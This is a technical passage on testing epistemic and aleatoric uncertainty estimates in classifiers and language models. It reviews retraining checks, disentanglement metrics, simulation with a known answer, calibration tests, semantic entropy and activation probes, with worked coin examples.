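A theorem supports this check for exact Bayesian inference. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that one more independent training example never raises the mutual information at an input on average. The expected fall equals the information that the new label gives about the label at that input, which can't be negative. For example, with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, the mutual information is 0.279 bits before any toss and 0.197 bits after one. The difference of 0.082 bits is the information that the first toss gives about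 the second.

A surprising example can still raise epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone is 98% sure that a coin has two heads, and otherwise considers every bias equally likely. The mutual information between the coin's bias and the next flip is 0.066 bits, but a single tail rules out the two-headed coin and raises it to 0.197 bits. The check should therefore use averages over many test inputs.

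When Fellaji and colleagues tested ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, the average mutual information mostly fell with more data, but there were clear exceptions. It also fell as the networks grew, which is the collapse described earlier. They attribute the exceptions to poor approximations of the posterior, not to mutual information itself. They also designed an extra training term that makes an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty highest when there are no data, and in their experiments it removed both the exceptions and the collapse.

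The companion check adds label noise. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) randomly swapped the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples. They left the inputs unchanged, so they expected aleatoric uncertainty to rise and epistemic uncertainty to stay roughly constant.

Whether it should stay constant depends on the measure. *Not Just How Much, But Where* approximates mutual information by half the sum, over the classes, of each probability's variance divided by its mean. For a Beta($a$, $b$) belief about a coin, this comes to

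$$\frac{1}{2(a+b+1)},$$

which depends on the number of tosses but not on how they landed. After 100 tosses and a uniform prior, the mutual information is about 0.007 bits whether 50 or 90 of them were heads. The variance is 2.6 times as large with 50 heads as with 90. A variance-based measure should therefore rise when label noise pushes probabilities towards 50%, and a test that penalises this would be unfair to it.

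On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that an ensemble's mutual information fell with more data and changed only a little with label noise. The aleatoric estimate did worse, rising with the size of the training set although the images were no more ambiguous. In the experiments described earlier, Wimmer and colleagues mostly saw the aleatoric estimate fall as the training set grew. The results may differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, and a network that has memorised a small training set tends to give confident predictions with low entropy.

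These two checks show only that the average epistemic uncertainty changes in the right direction. A method could pass both by calculating one value from the size of the training set and assigning it to every scan.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data

The usual next step is to test whether the epistemic estimate is higher on unfamiliar inputs, or whether labelling the inputs with the highest estimates improves the classifier. Unlike the retraining checks, both tests examine individual inputs. But their results depend only on how the estimates rank the inputs, as we saw with evidential methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Passing either test therefore doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

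The ranking that these tests reward is also not quite the right one. Paplhám and colleagues work out the best possible score for each task. For detection, it is the ratio of two densities,

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

which doesn't involve the labels at all. For choosing one training example, it is the expected fall in the retrained model's error over all inputs. Regret, by contrast, is the current model's avoidable error on one input.

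The difference is visible in a regression problem that has one rapidly oscillating stretch, one with few training points and one with noisy data. The best detector flags the stretch with few points, even where the model's predictions happen to be good. Ranking by regret flags the places where the predictions are wrong, and ranking by total expected error flags the noisy stretch.

Their experiments with real images show the same disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, they ranked fourteen methods by how well each one's epistemic estimate identified true regret. This ranking correlated at 0.93 across training runs with different random seeds, so it was not just noise. Its correlation with the ranking by detection was only 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the training images and 0.04 for very different ones, and its correlation with the ranking by data selection was also 0.18. On a dataset of faces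 with several age guesses per face, the correlations with detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, but the correlation with data selection was about zero.

A good detection result may not come from the epistemic part of the estimate. de Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and tested whether each estimate could detect examples of that class. Averaged over four datasets, an ensemble's epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 74.1%, and its aleatoric estimate had 74.3%. With dropout, the aleatoric estimate did better, at 71.7% against 64.9%. Anyone who reports a detection score should therefore also report the score for softmax entropy or the aleatoric estimate.

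### Whether the two estimates are separate

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates always rise and fall together, a hospital can't use them to decide whether to order another test or ask a radiologist. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this with twelve methods that produce second-order distributions. They applied the entropy split to each method's output and calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates over the test images. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and were at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

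Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate somewhat, because the true quantities can also be correlated. For example, if ambiguous images are rare in the training set, a network will have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 on ImageNet and attributed the rest to the decomposition.

That conclusion seems sound for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. Paplhám and colleagues calculated the true aleatoric and epistemic parts of the loss for networks tested on CIFAR-10H and found a correlation of 0.87 between them. The correlation of 0.88 between the estimates on CIFAR-10 may therefore be close to correct, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and measures.

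A low correlation doesn't prove success either. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between softmax entropy and the Mahalanobis distance, the feature-based score introduced earlier. The distance was unrelated to human disagreement about the images, as an epistemic estimate should be. It was also the best detector of corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

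de Jong and colleagues replace this correlation with two criteria. *Consistency* means that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty, and *orthogonality* means that it does not follow the other kind when the two vary independently. They test both by retraining. Let $u_a$ and $u_e$ be the average estimates over the test set. In the label-noise experiment, the error rate stands in for the true aleatoric uncertainty $U_a$. In the data-size experiment, it stands in for the true epistemic uncertainty $U_e$. With $\rho$ as the correlation across the retrained models, the *disentanglement error* is

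$$\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big).$$

A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. Suppose a method reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate, and that total correlates perfectly with the error rate. All four correlations are then 1, so the method passes both consistency tests, fails both orthogonality tests, and scores 0.5. The next table compares this method with three ensembles that use the entropy split.

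| Estimates | $u_a$ and noise (ideal 1) | $u_e$ and data size (ideal 1) | $u_a$ and data size (ideal 0) | $u_e$ and noise (ideal 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, reported twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

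(The last two correlation columns show absolute values.) The ImageNet ensemble's epistemic estimate passes both its tests, but its aleatoric estimate correlates almost perfectly with the amount of training data. The pretrained ensemble does slightly worse than reporting one number for both estimates. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also found that its measures reacted more to label noise when the network was pretrained. Since most people now start from a pretrained network, results for networks trained from scratch may not apply to theirs.

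The disentanglement error also has limitations. The ImageNet correlations come from only four training-set sizes and four noise levels, and they use averages over the whole test set. de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee that the estimates are separate for individual inputs.

Christensen and colleagues use a different test on medical images. They check whether the epistemic estimate is better than the aleatoric one at detecting unfamiliar scans, and whether the aleatoric estimate is better at predicting where experts disagree. Ensembles did best on this test too. But the researchers caution that the result also depends on the task and the model's capacity, so the test is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute measure.

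### Comparing estimates with a known answer

To find out whether an estimate is correct for individual inputs, one needs data for which the correct epistemic uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built such data by simulation:

1. Take the inputs from a real dataset and discard the labels.
2. Draw a random function from a known prior, and use it to generate new labels with a known amount of noise.
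3. Apply Bayes' rule with that same prior and noise model to find which functions remain plausible after seeing the training set.
4. Train the method being tested on the same training set, and compare its estimates with the answer from the third step.

They define the correct epistemic uncertainty as the expected excess loss of the model's actual prediction over all the functions that remain plausible. For squared error, with $f(x)$ as the plausible function's value, $\bar f(x)$ as its average and $\hat a(x)$ as the model's prediction, this is

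$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat a(x)\big)^2 .$$

The same formula works for a coin. With a uniform prior and 1 head in 2 tosses, the probability of heads has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. If a model predicts 0.8, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. The variance alone would leave out the 0.09, which is the squared error from predicting 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the true probability happened to be 0.8, the model's squared distance from it would be zero, although nobody could have learned that from two tosses.

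Wizgall and colleagues combined 13 tabular datasets with three families of priors, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data to make 312 tasks. They scored 17 methods by the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the correct values. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods, a variational latent Gaussian process and a version of SNGP (the distance-preserving architecture mentioned earlier), both use Gaussian processes. Evidential learning was among the worst. The ranking was similar across datasets and priors, although methods did better when the data came from a prior like their own.

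Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance term more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that ensembles and similar methods miss bias. It also affects how entangled the epistemic and aleatoric estimates seem. Wizgall and colleagues measure entanglement by subtracting the correlation between the correct epistemic and aleatoric values from the correlation between a method's estimates, so a positive difference means the estimates are more correlated than they should be.

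| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess over the full quantity | Excess over the variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| Evidential learning | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |

Most of the correlation in the first three rows is therefore real when measured against the variance. This is a milder problem than Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, but the tasks are very different. Low excess entanglement did not imply accurate estimates. For example, SNGP was more accurate than the ensemble, although its estimates were more entangled.

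The simulated tasks also help check whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good test of epistemic uncertainty estimates. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used red wines as unfamiliar inputs. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and the methods that detected them best were largely those with the most accurate estimates. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The ensemble was now the best detector, with an AUROC of 67%, while SNGP fell from 98% to 55%, and the detection and accuracy rankings barely agreed. A method's success at detecting one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect another.

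All of these tasks involve predicting a number, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to image classifiers. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the uncertainty estimates, even though the correct values are available. Someone testing a particular classifier could use the same procedure with simulated labels for their own kind of input, and also compare the size of each estimate with the correct value. The result would still depend on whether the simulated functions resemble the real one.

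### What single labels can certify

Hoarau proposes a test that needs neither repeated labels nor a simulation. A two-class ensemble is *epistemically calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from its members, label 1 occurs as often as the members predict on average. Hoarau shows that this holds exactly when the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the actual frequency of label 1 equals the ensemble's reported variance.

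To measure violations, Hoarau sorts inputs into bins according to all the members' predictions. In each bin, let $r$ be the actual frequency of label 1, $c_m$ the average prediction of member $m$, and $v$ the average reported variance. The bin's error is

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r-c_m)^2 - v\right|,$$

and the *expected epistemic calibration error* averages this over the bins, weighted by the number of inputs in each.

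This looks like a test of the reported variance, but the variance almost cancels. With $\bar c$ as the average of the $c_m$,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(r-c_m)^2 = (r-\bar c)^2 + \frac1M\sum_{m}(c_m-\bar c)^2 .$$

The last term is the variance of the members' average predictions. If the inputs in a bin receive nearly the same predictions, this variance is approximately $v$, so subtracting $v$ leaves about $(r-\bar c)^2$, the squared error of the mean prediction. This error doesn't depend on how far apart the members' predictions are.

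For example, suppose half the members predict "always heads" for a fair coin and half predict "always tails". The mean is 0.5 and the reported variance is 0.25, although the correct variance is zero. Each member is 0.5 away from the actual frequency, so the average squared distance equals the reported variance and the error is zero. The next table adds the mixed group of clear scans, for which the correct variance is 0.25.

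| Inputs | Members' predictions | Squared distance | Reported variance | Calibration error | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | All 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | Half 0, half 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear scans, mixed | All 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clear scans, mixed | Half 0, half 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

All four cases get a perfect score, but the reported variance is right in only two of them. No other formula could fix this, because single labels from the two groups follow the same distribution.

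Hoarau's measure tests whether the mean prediction is calibrated separately for each pattern of disagreement, which is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble predicts 70% on average for two equally large groups of scans. Its members agree on the first group, where 90% of patients need a cast, and disagree on the second, where 50% do. The 70% is calibrated over both groups together, but the measure gives an error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ because the members' disagreement contains information about the outcome that is not reflected in the mean prediction.

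Hoarau's results fit this interpretation. On two overlapping clouds of points, Bayesian logistic regression had almost no error because its assumptions matched the data. The error of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. It rose almost tenfold as noise in the training set increased. On features from CIFAR-10 images, with each class tested against all the others, dropout and DropConnect did well. Among the methods the measure is meant for, random forests did worst and Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries, did second worst. These are real differences in the mean predictions, but they don't show that dropout reports the right spread.

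Tests for credal sets have a similar limitation. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) tests whether some weighted average of several classifiers is calibrated. The weights have to be the same for every input, so the test can reject a set in which different classifiers are right about different inputs. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) let the weights vary by input and train a small network to find them. They then simulate labels from the resulting predictions to see how large a calibration error could arise by chance.

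If the true probabilities lie inside the set for every input, some choice of weights reproduces them exactly, and that choice is calibrated. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that the set is wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence that the set is right, because calibration is only a necessary condition, as Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a set that contains only 50% passes for the mixed group of clear scans, even though every true probability there is 0 or 1. A set that runs from 0% to 100% for every input always passes but is useless.

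### The minimum evidence to ask for

Someone who claims that a classifier "knows what it does not know" should be able to provide the following.

1. **A decision and a loss.** The evidence for sending scans to a radiologist differs from the evidence for choosing which scans to label.
2. **Retraining results for both estimates**, with less data and with noisier labels. The network should have the same architecture and pretraining as the one in use.
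3. **Detection results beside a softmax baseline.** The unfamiliar inputs should resemble those expected in use, such as scans from a new machine, and the familiar ones should include ambiguous cases.
4. **A check of the size against repeated labels.** Group the inputs by reported variance, and in each group compare the average variance with the average of $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$, the estimate of squared error from the previous section.

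The last check needs many labels. At a prediction of 50%, each product is either 0.25 or −0.25, so 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.008. That is small enough to reject a reported variance of 0.01 if the true squared error is 0.05, but not if the true squared error is 0.02.

If you can't get repeated labels, a simulation with a known answer is the best substitute. If neither is available, good results on the second and third items support using the classifier to rank inputs for review. They don't support comparing its epistemic uncertainty with the cost of that review.

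## Applying the argument to language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, so it is a classifier with one class per token. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, describe how this works. Most of the network converts the text so far into a vector $e$. The last layer multiplies $e$ by a matrix $W$ and applies a softmax:

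$$\hat p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \mathrm{softmax}(We).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy on the token that came next. The earlier arguments about X-rays therefore apply at every step. The training text also has the same shortage of repeated labels, because a context longer than a few tokens rarely occurs more than a handful of times.

### A coin toss and an unlearned fact

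Hüllermeier and Waegeman's comparison of a coin toss with the Swahili word "kichwa" also applies to language models. A model that has learned about coins but not about this word may give "yes" and "no" 50% each, both when asked whether a fair coin landed heads and when asked whether "kichwa" means head. More training data could help only with the word. As *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, nothing could improve on 50% for a fair coin.

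Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained a small language model on two kinds of artificial question, each with a one-bit answer. For the first kind, they drew the answer at random once and kept it. For the second, they drew a new answer each time the question appeared. In the examples they show, the model gave the two possible answers roughly equal probability for both kinds of question. They then put the question in the prompt twice, with an answer after the first copy. The model favoured that answer, even if it was wrong, when the question had a fixed answer, but its probabilities stayed the same when the answer was random.

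Pair prediction, as in the experiment with the digits of π, relies on the same principle. The first bit of each question in that experiment marked its type, which made the task easier, but ordinary text has no such marker. Ahdritz and colleagues used the method on Wikipedia articles to predict whether a larger model would be confident about the next token. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the method's AUROC was 68% to 71%, compared with 52% to 56% for the entropy of the model's original prediction. For Pythia, another family of models, the method did little better than guessing.

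### Ambiguity makes a distribution harder to learn

Token entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and Zucchet and colleagues show that one tends to cause the other. They consider a context that $k$ different tokens can follow with equal probability, in a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. A larger $k$ makes the true distribution harder to learn for several reasons:

- The number of contexts that the last layer can store is proportional to $1/k$.
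- To represent every such distribution exactly, the vector $e$ needs at least $2k$ dimensions.
- Late in training, the divergence from the true distribution after time $t$ is about $k(d-k)/(td)$. With a large vocabulary, it is about ten times as high for ten possible tokens as for one.
- Each training example contains only one of the possible tokens. This sampling noise leaves an error proportional to $(k-1)/k$, which is zero for one possible token and already half its maximum for two.

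To test this, Zucchet and colleagues generated text in which the previous two words determined the exact probabilities of the next. They trained a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on 100 million tokens of this text. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were worse for the more ambiguous ones. It gave too much probability to words that could not come next, which made its entropy higher than the true entropy. Using the model's entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty would therefore give an overestimate. Training on the full distribution instead of single sampled words improved predictions mostly in ambiguous contexts.

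The same trend appeared in OLMo-2 1B, a model trained on natural text, but that test had to use the predictions of a 13-billion-parameter version as the ground truth. If the larger model makes errors, some of the apparent ambiguity in the text may come from that model's lack of knowledge.

### Training a model to report how often a context occurred

Evidential learning, which adds a total count to the predicted probabilities, can also be applied to next-token prediction. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested it on the text of *Moby-Dick* with a model that predicts the next character from the previous eight. This task is small enough that one can count exactly how often each eight-character context occurs in the training text.

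Wang's network outputs the class probabilities $m$ and the total $S$ separately, and the Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha = Sm$. Wang trained one version with a standard evidential loss and another with cross-entropy plus an extra loss that pulled $\log S$ towards $\log(4.8 + n)$, where $n$ is the context's count. Wang left a fifth of the contexts out of the extra loss to test whether the network could estimate their counts.

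On these contexts, the standard evidential total had a correlation of 0.001 with the true count after controlling for confidence and entropy. With the extra loss, the correlation was 0.20. Wang also compared pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, where one context occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times. The network trained on counts gave the more common context a higher total in 82% of the pairs, compared with 53% for the standard evidential network. The count-trained total also detected contexts absent from the training text with an AUROC of 77%, while softmax entropy scored 49%, which is no better than chance.

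This shows that a network can learn something like the difference between 2 tosses and 2,000 if someone supplies the counts. But its estimates were inaccurate. Predicting the same count for every context gave a smaller average error, because most contexts are rare.

The total also did only about as well as random rejection when used to decide which predictions to reject. Averaged over different rejection rates, the error among the remaining predictions was 52%, compared with 28% for entropy. But when each rejection carries a fixed penalty, the decision should depend on total uncertainty, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could do worse than entropy on this test. A fairer test would use a decision that depends on how much a better model could improve the prediction.

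### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy over tokens also includes uncertainty about wording, because many wordings can express the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start half its answers with "Paris" and half with "The capital is Paris". The first token then has an entropy of 1 bit, although there is no uncertainty about the answer.

Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. The method, as described in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate model judges that each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. If six of ten answers mean Paris and four mean Lyon, it is 0.97 bits, however the answers are worded.

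Grouping answers by meaning turns free text back into ordinary classification, with one class per meaning, and the result is again a single probability vector. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if a model gives the same wrong answer five times, its semantic entropy is zero, and concludes that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. This conclusion needs qualification, as it did for softmax, because the spread of answers to the question about "kichwa" comes entirely from ignorance.

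*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves that no score computed from the predicted distribution alone can determine its divergence from the true one. The true distribution might equal the prediction, making the divergence zero, or it might put all its weight on the answer with the lowest predicted probability. With $K$ possible answers, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is then at least $\log K$.

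They also explain why semantic entropy nevertheless does well on most benchmarks. If every question has exactly one correct answer, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that splits its answers 70–30 then has a divergence of at least $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$ nats, whichever answer is correct. High entropy therefore guarantees a substantial divergence. The divergence can also be large when entropy is low, because the model may be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if its average loss is low.

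To test what happens when a question has several correct answers, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for two sets of questions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. When the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, the estimated probabilities are 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. The next table gives the chance, in percent, that each signal correctly ranks two questions by how far the model diverges from the estimated distribution. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and guessing would score 50.

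| Signal | One correct answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA\*) | Several (AmbigQA\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91 | 52–59 | 57–67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87 | 50–51 | 58–60 |
| Linear probe of activations | 65–75 | 57–65 | 56–59 |

I put more weight on the proof than on the size of this drop. A model that always answers "fuel" is always right, but the benchmark gives it a large epistemic error because its answers don't match Wikipedia's frequencies. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

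### Comparing models and clarifying the question

Asking several models gives a second-order distribution over meanings. *CoE* (2026) groups all the models' answers together and applies the entropy split, which can expose confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of two models that each consistently repeat a different wrong answer, so only comparing them reveals a problem.

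The method assumes that disagreement between models measures their lack of knowledge. Like any ensemble, it misses errors that all the models share. It also counts disagreement between correct answers. If one model always answers "fuel" and another always answers "oxygen", the method assigns 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, although both answers are right.

Another approach keeps one model and varies the question. Asked when *The Office* ended, a model might answer 2003 or 2013, because there was a British version and an American one. Hou and colleagues had a model write clarified versions of a question and then answer each one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this reverses the usual interpretation of disagreement. Differences between the answers to the clarified versions count as aleatoric, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification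 counts as epistemic.

This assumes that a fully specified question has only one answer, which is false for the coin. The next table shows how each split classifies three cases where every model's answers divide 50–50.

| Question | Correct reading | Split across models | Split across clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the fair coin land heads? | Aleatoric | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| When did *The Office* end? | Aleatoric | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
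| Does "kichwa" mean head? | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) combines the two methods by asking several models every clarified version of a question. It separates disagreement between models, disagreement between clarifications, and a remainder that it calls residual aleatoric uncertainty. The combined method handles the coin and *The Office* correctly, but if all the models are equally unsure about "kichwa", that uncertainty is still counted in the residual.

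### Measuring ambiguity without answers

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) argues against using a model's answers to measure how ambiguous a question is, because the answers also depend on what the model has learned. A model that has learned only the date for the American version of *The Office* may give it for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes the question seem more ambiguous than it is.

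The method has a model write clarifications, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. The model can also estimate how likely each interpretation is. The method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 63.3% across text questions, questions about images and database queries, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

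The improvement is small and the score is still low, but another experiment supports the argument about answers. Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. When they used a smaller model, the AUROC of answer-based methods fell by up to 4.2 points on one dataset, although the questions were just as ambiguous.

The method measures only ambiguity in the question. It gives the coin toss a score of zero because that question has one clear meaning. Estimating epistemic uncertainty still requires another method. The model that generates the interpretations may also miss some.

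### Looking inside the network

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on a small model's activations to predict whether a larger model would be confident about the next token. They used tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, so that entropy alone could not predict the larger model's confidence. When the small model had 7 billion parameters and the larger one had 65 billion, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 93%, while the best entropy threshold reached 54%. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored 79% on code.

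The activations therefore contain information that the output entropy does not. Treating this information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty assumes that the larger model is uncertain only when the text is truly unpredictable. This assumption fails for facts that neither model has learned, which are labeled "aleatoric". The high scores also come from an easier version of the task that left out intermediate cases. Accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75% when those cases were included.

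Most recent probes predict whether an answer is correct. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) finds that even simple linear probes do well on questions like those they were trained on, while more structured features are more robust on new kinds of questions. Probes for correctness target total uncertainty. Guesses about the coin and about "kichwa" are both wrong half the time, so a perfect probe would give 50% for each. It would isolate epistemic uncertainty only if every question had one answer that the model could have learned.

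Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a definition that does separate the two. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the true one, and they approximate the truth by the same model with an ideal prompt. The two versions share the matrix $W$, so if $h$ and $h^*$ are their last hidden vectors, the divergence is at most

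$$2\,\|W\|\,\|h^* - h\|.$$

Nobody knows $h^*$, so Bakman and colleagues guess which features would differ. They study questions about a supplied document and choose three features: reliance on the document, comprehension of it, and honesty. For example, they find the activation direction for reliance by comparing activations under the instructions "look at the context" and "use your own knowledge". They then use 256 labelled answers to choose the layers and weight the three features.

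The idea of an ideal prompt makes sense here because the document contains the answer. For "kichwa", the prompt would have to supply the missing fact. Across three datasets and three models, the method was best or tied for best at rejecting wrong answers in seven of nine cases. In one of the other two, it did worse than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These results don't show that the score is purely epistemic, because the weights come from training on correctness and the three features aren't guaranteed to capture most of the gap.

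Gradients offer another internal signal. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty at each token by how strongly the token's probability responds to small changes in the weights. This treats all the weights as equally uncertain, so the amount of training data has no direct effect. For example, if a model's only weight is the log-odds of heads, a coin tossed twice and one tossed 2,000 times get the same estimate when the model gives both a 50% chance of heads. The paper combines this estimate with two aleatoric ones to predict whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer, with an AUROC of up to 81%. The aleatoric estimates alone did almost as well as the combination, and slightly better than the epistemic estimate.

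### When a model says that it does not know

A language model, unlike an image classifier, can describe its uncertainty in words. Given a question about "kichwa", it might output "I don't know", or an answer with a stated 50% chance of being correct. This ability seems to remove the need for a second-order distribution.

Such a reply is a first-order prediction about a different event, whether the answer is correct. When the answer can be checked, one can train this prediction with a proper scoring rule. As Ahdritz and colleagues recount, Kadavath and colleagues trained large models in 2022 to predict whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were accurate on familiar questions and remained informative on unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues had similar success on arithmetic problems that year, using confidence stated in words.

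Both studies used questions with one known answer, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic. For the coin, a model with well-trained confidence should also output 50%, so the number alone doesn't show whether looking something up would help.

A model can also say that nobody could predict the coin, whereas a dictionary would settle the meaning of "kichwa". This useful distinction doesn't contradict the theorem that no loss on labels can reward honest second-order reports. The theorem covers losses that depend only on the answer, but people can also label questions by whether they have a fixed answer or several meanings. Asking models directly about ambiguity has worked less well so far. In experiments by Nahum and colleagues, models' own ratings of ambiguity had an average AUROC of 58%, five points below the method based on interpretations. The models were all at least a year old, so newer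 ones may do better.

A language model's stated confidence also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A confidence of 70% may be based on thousands of similar questions with checked answers, or on none. Nobody can check some answers, such as whether a patient's bone would have healed without a cast, so there is no record of right and wrong answers for training or testing the model's confidence on those questions.
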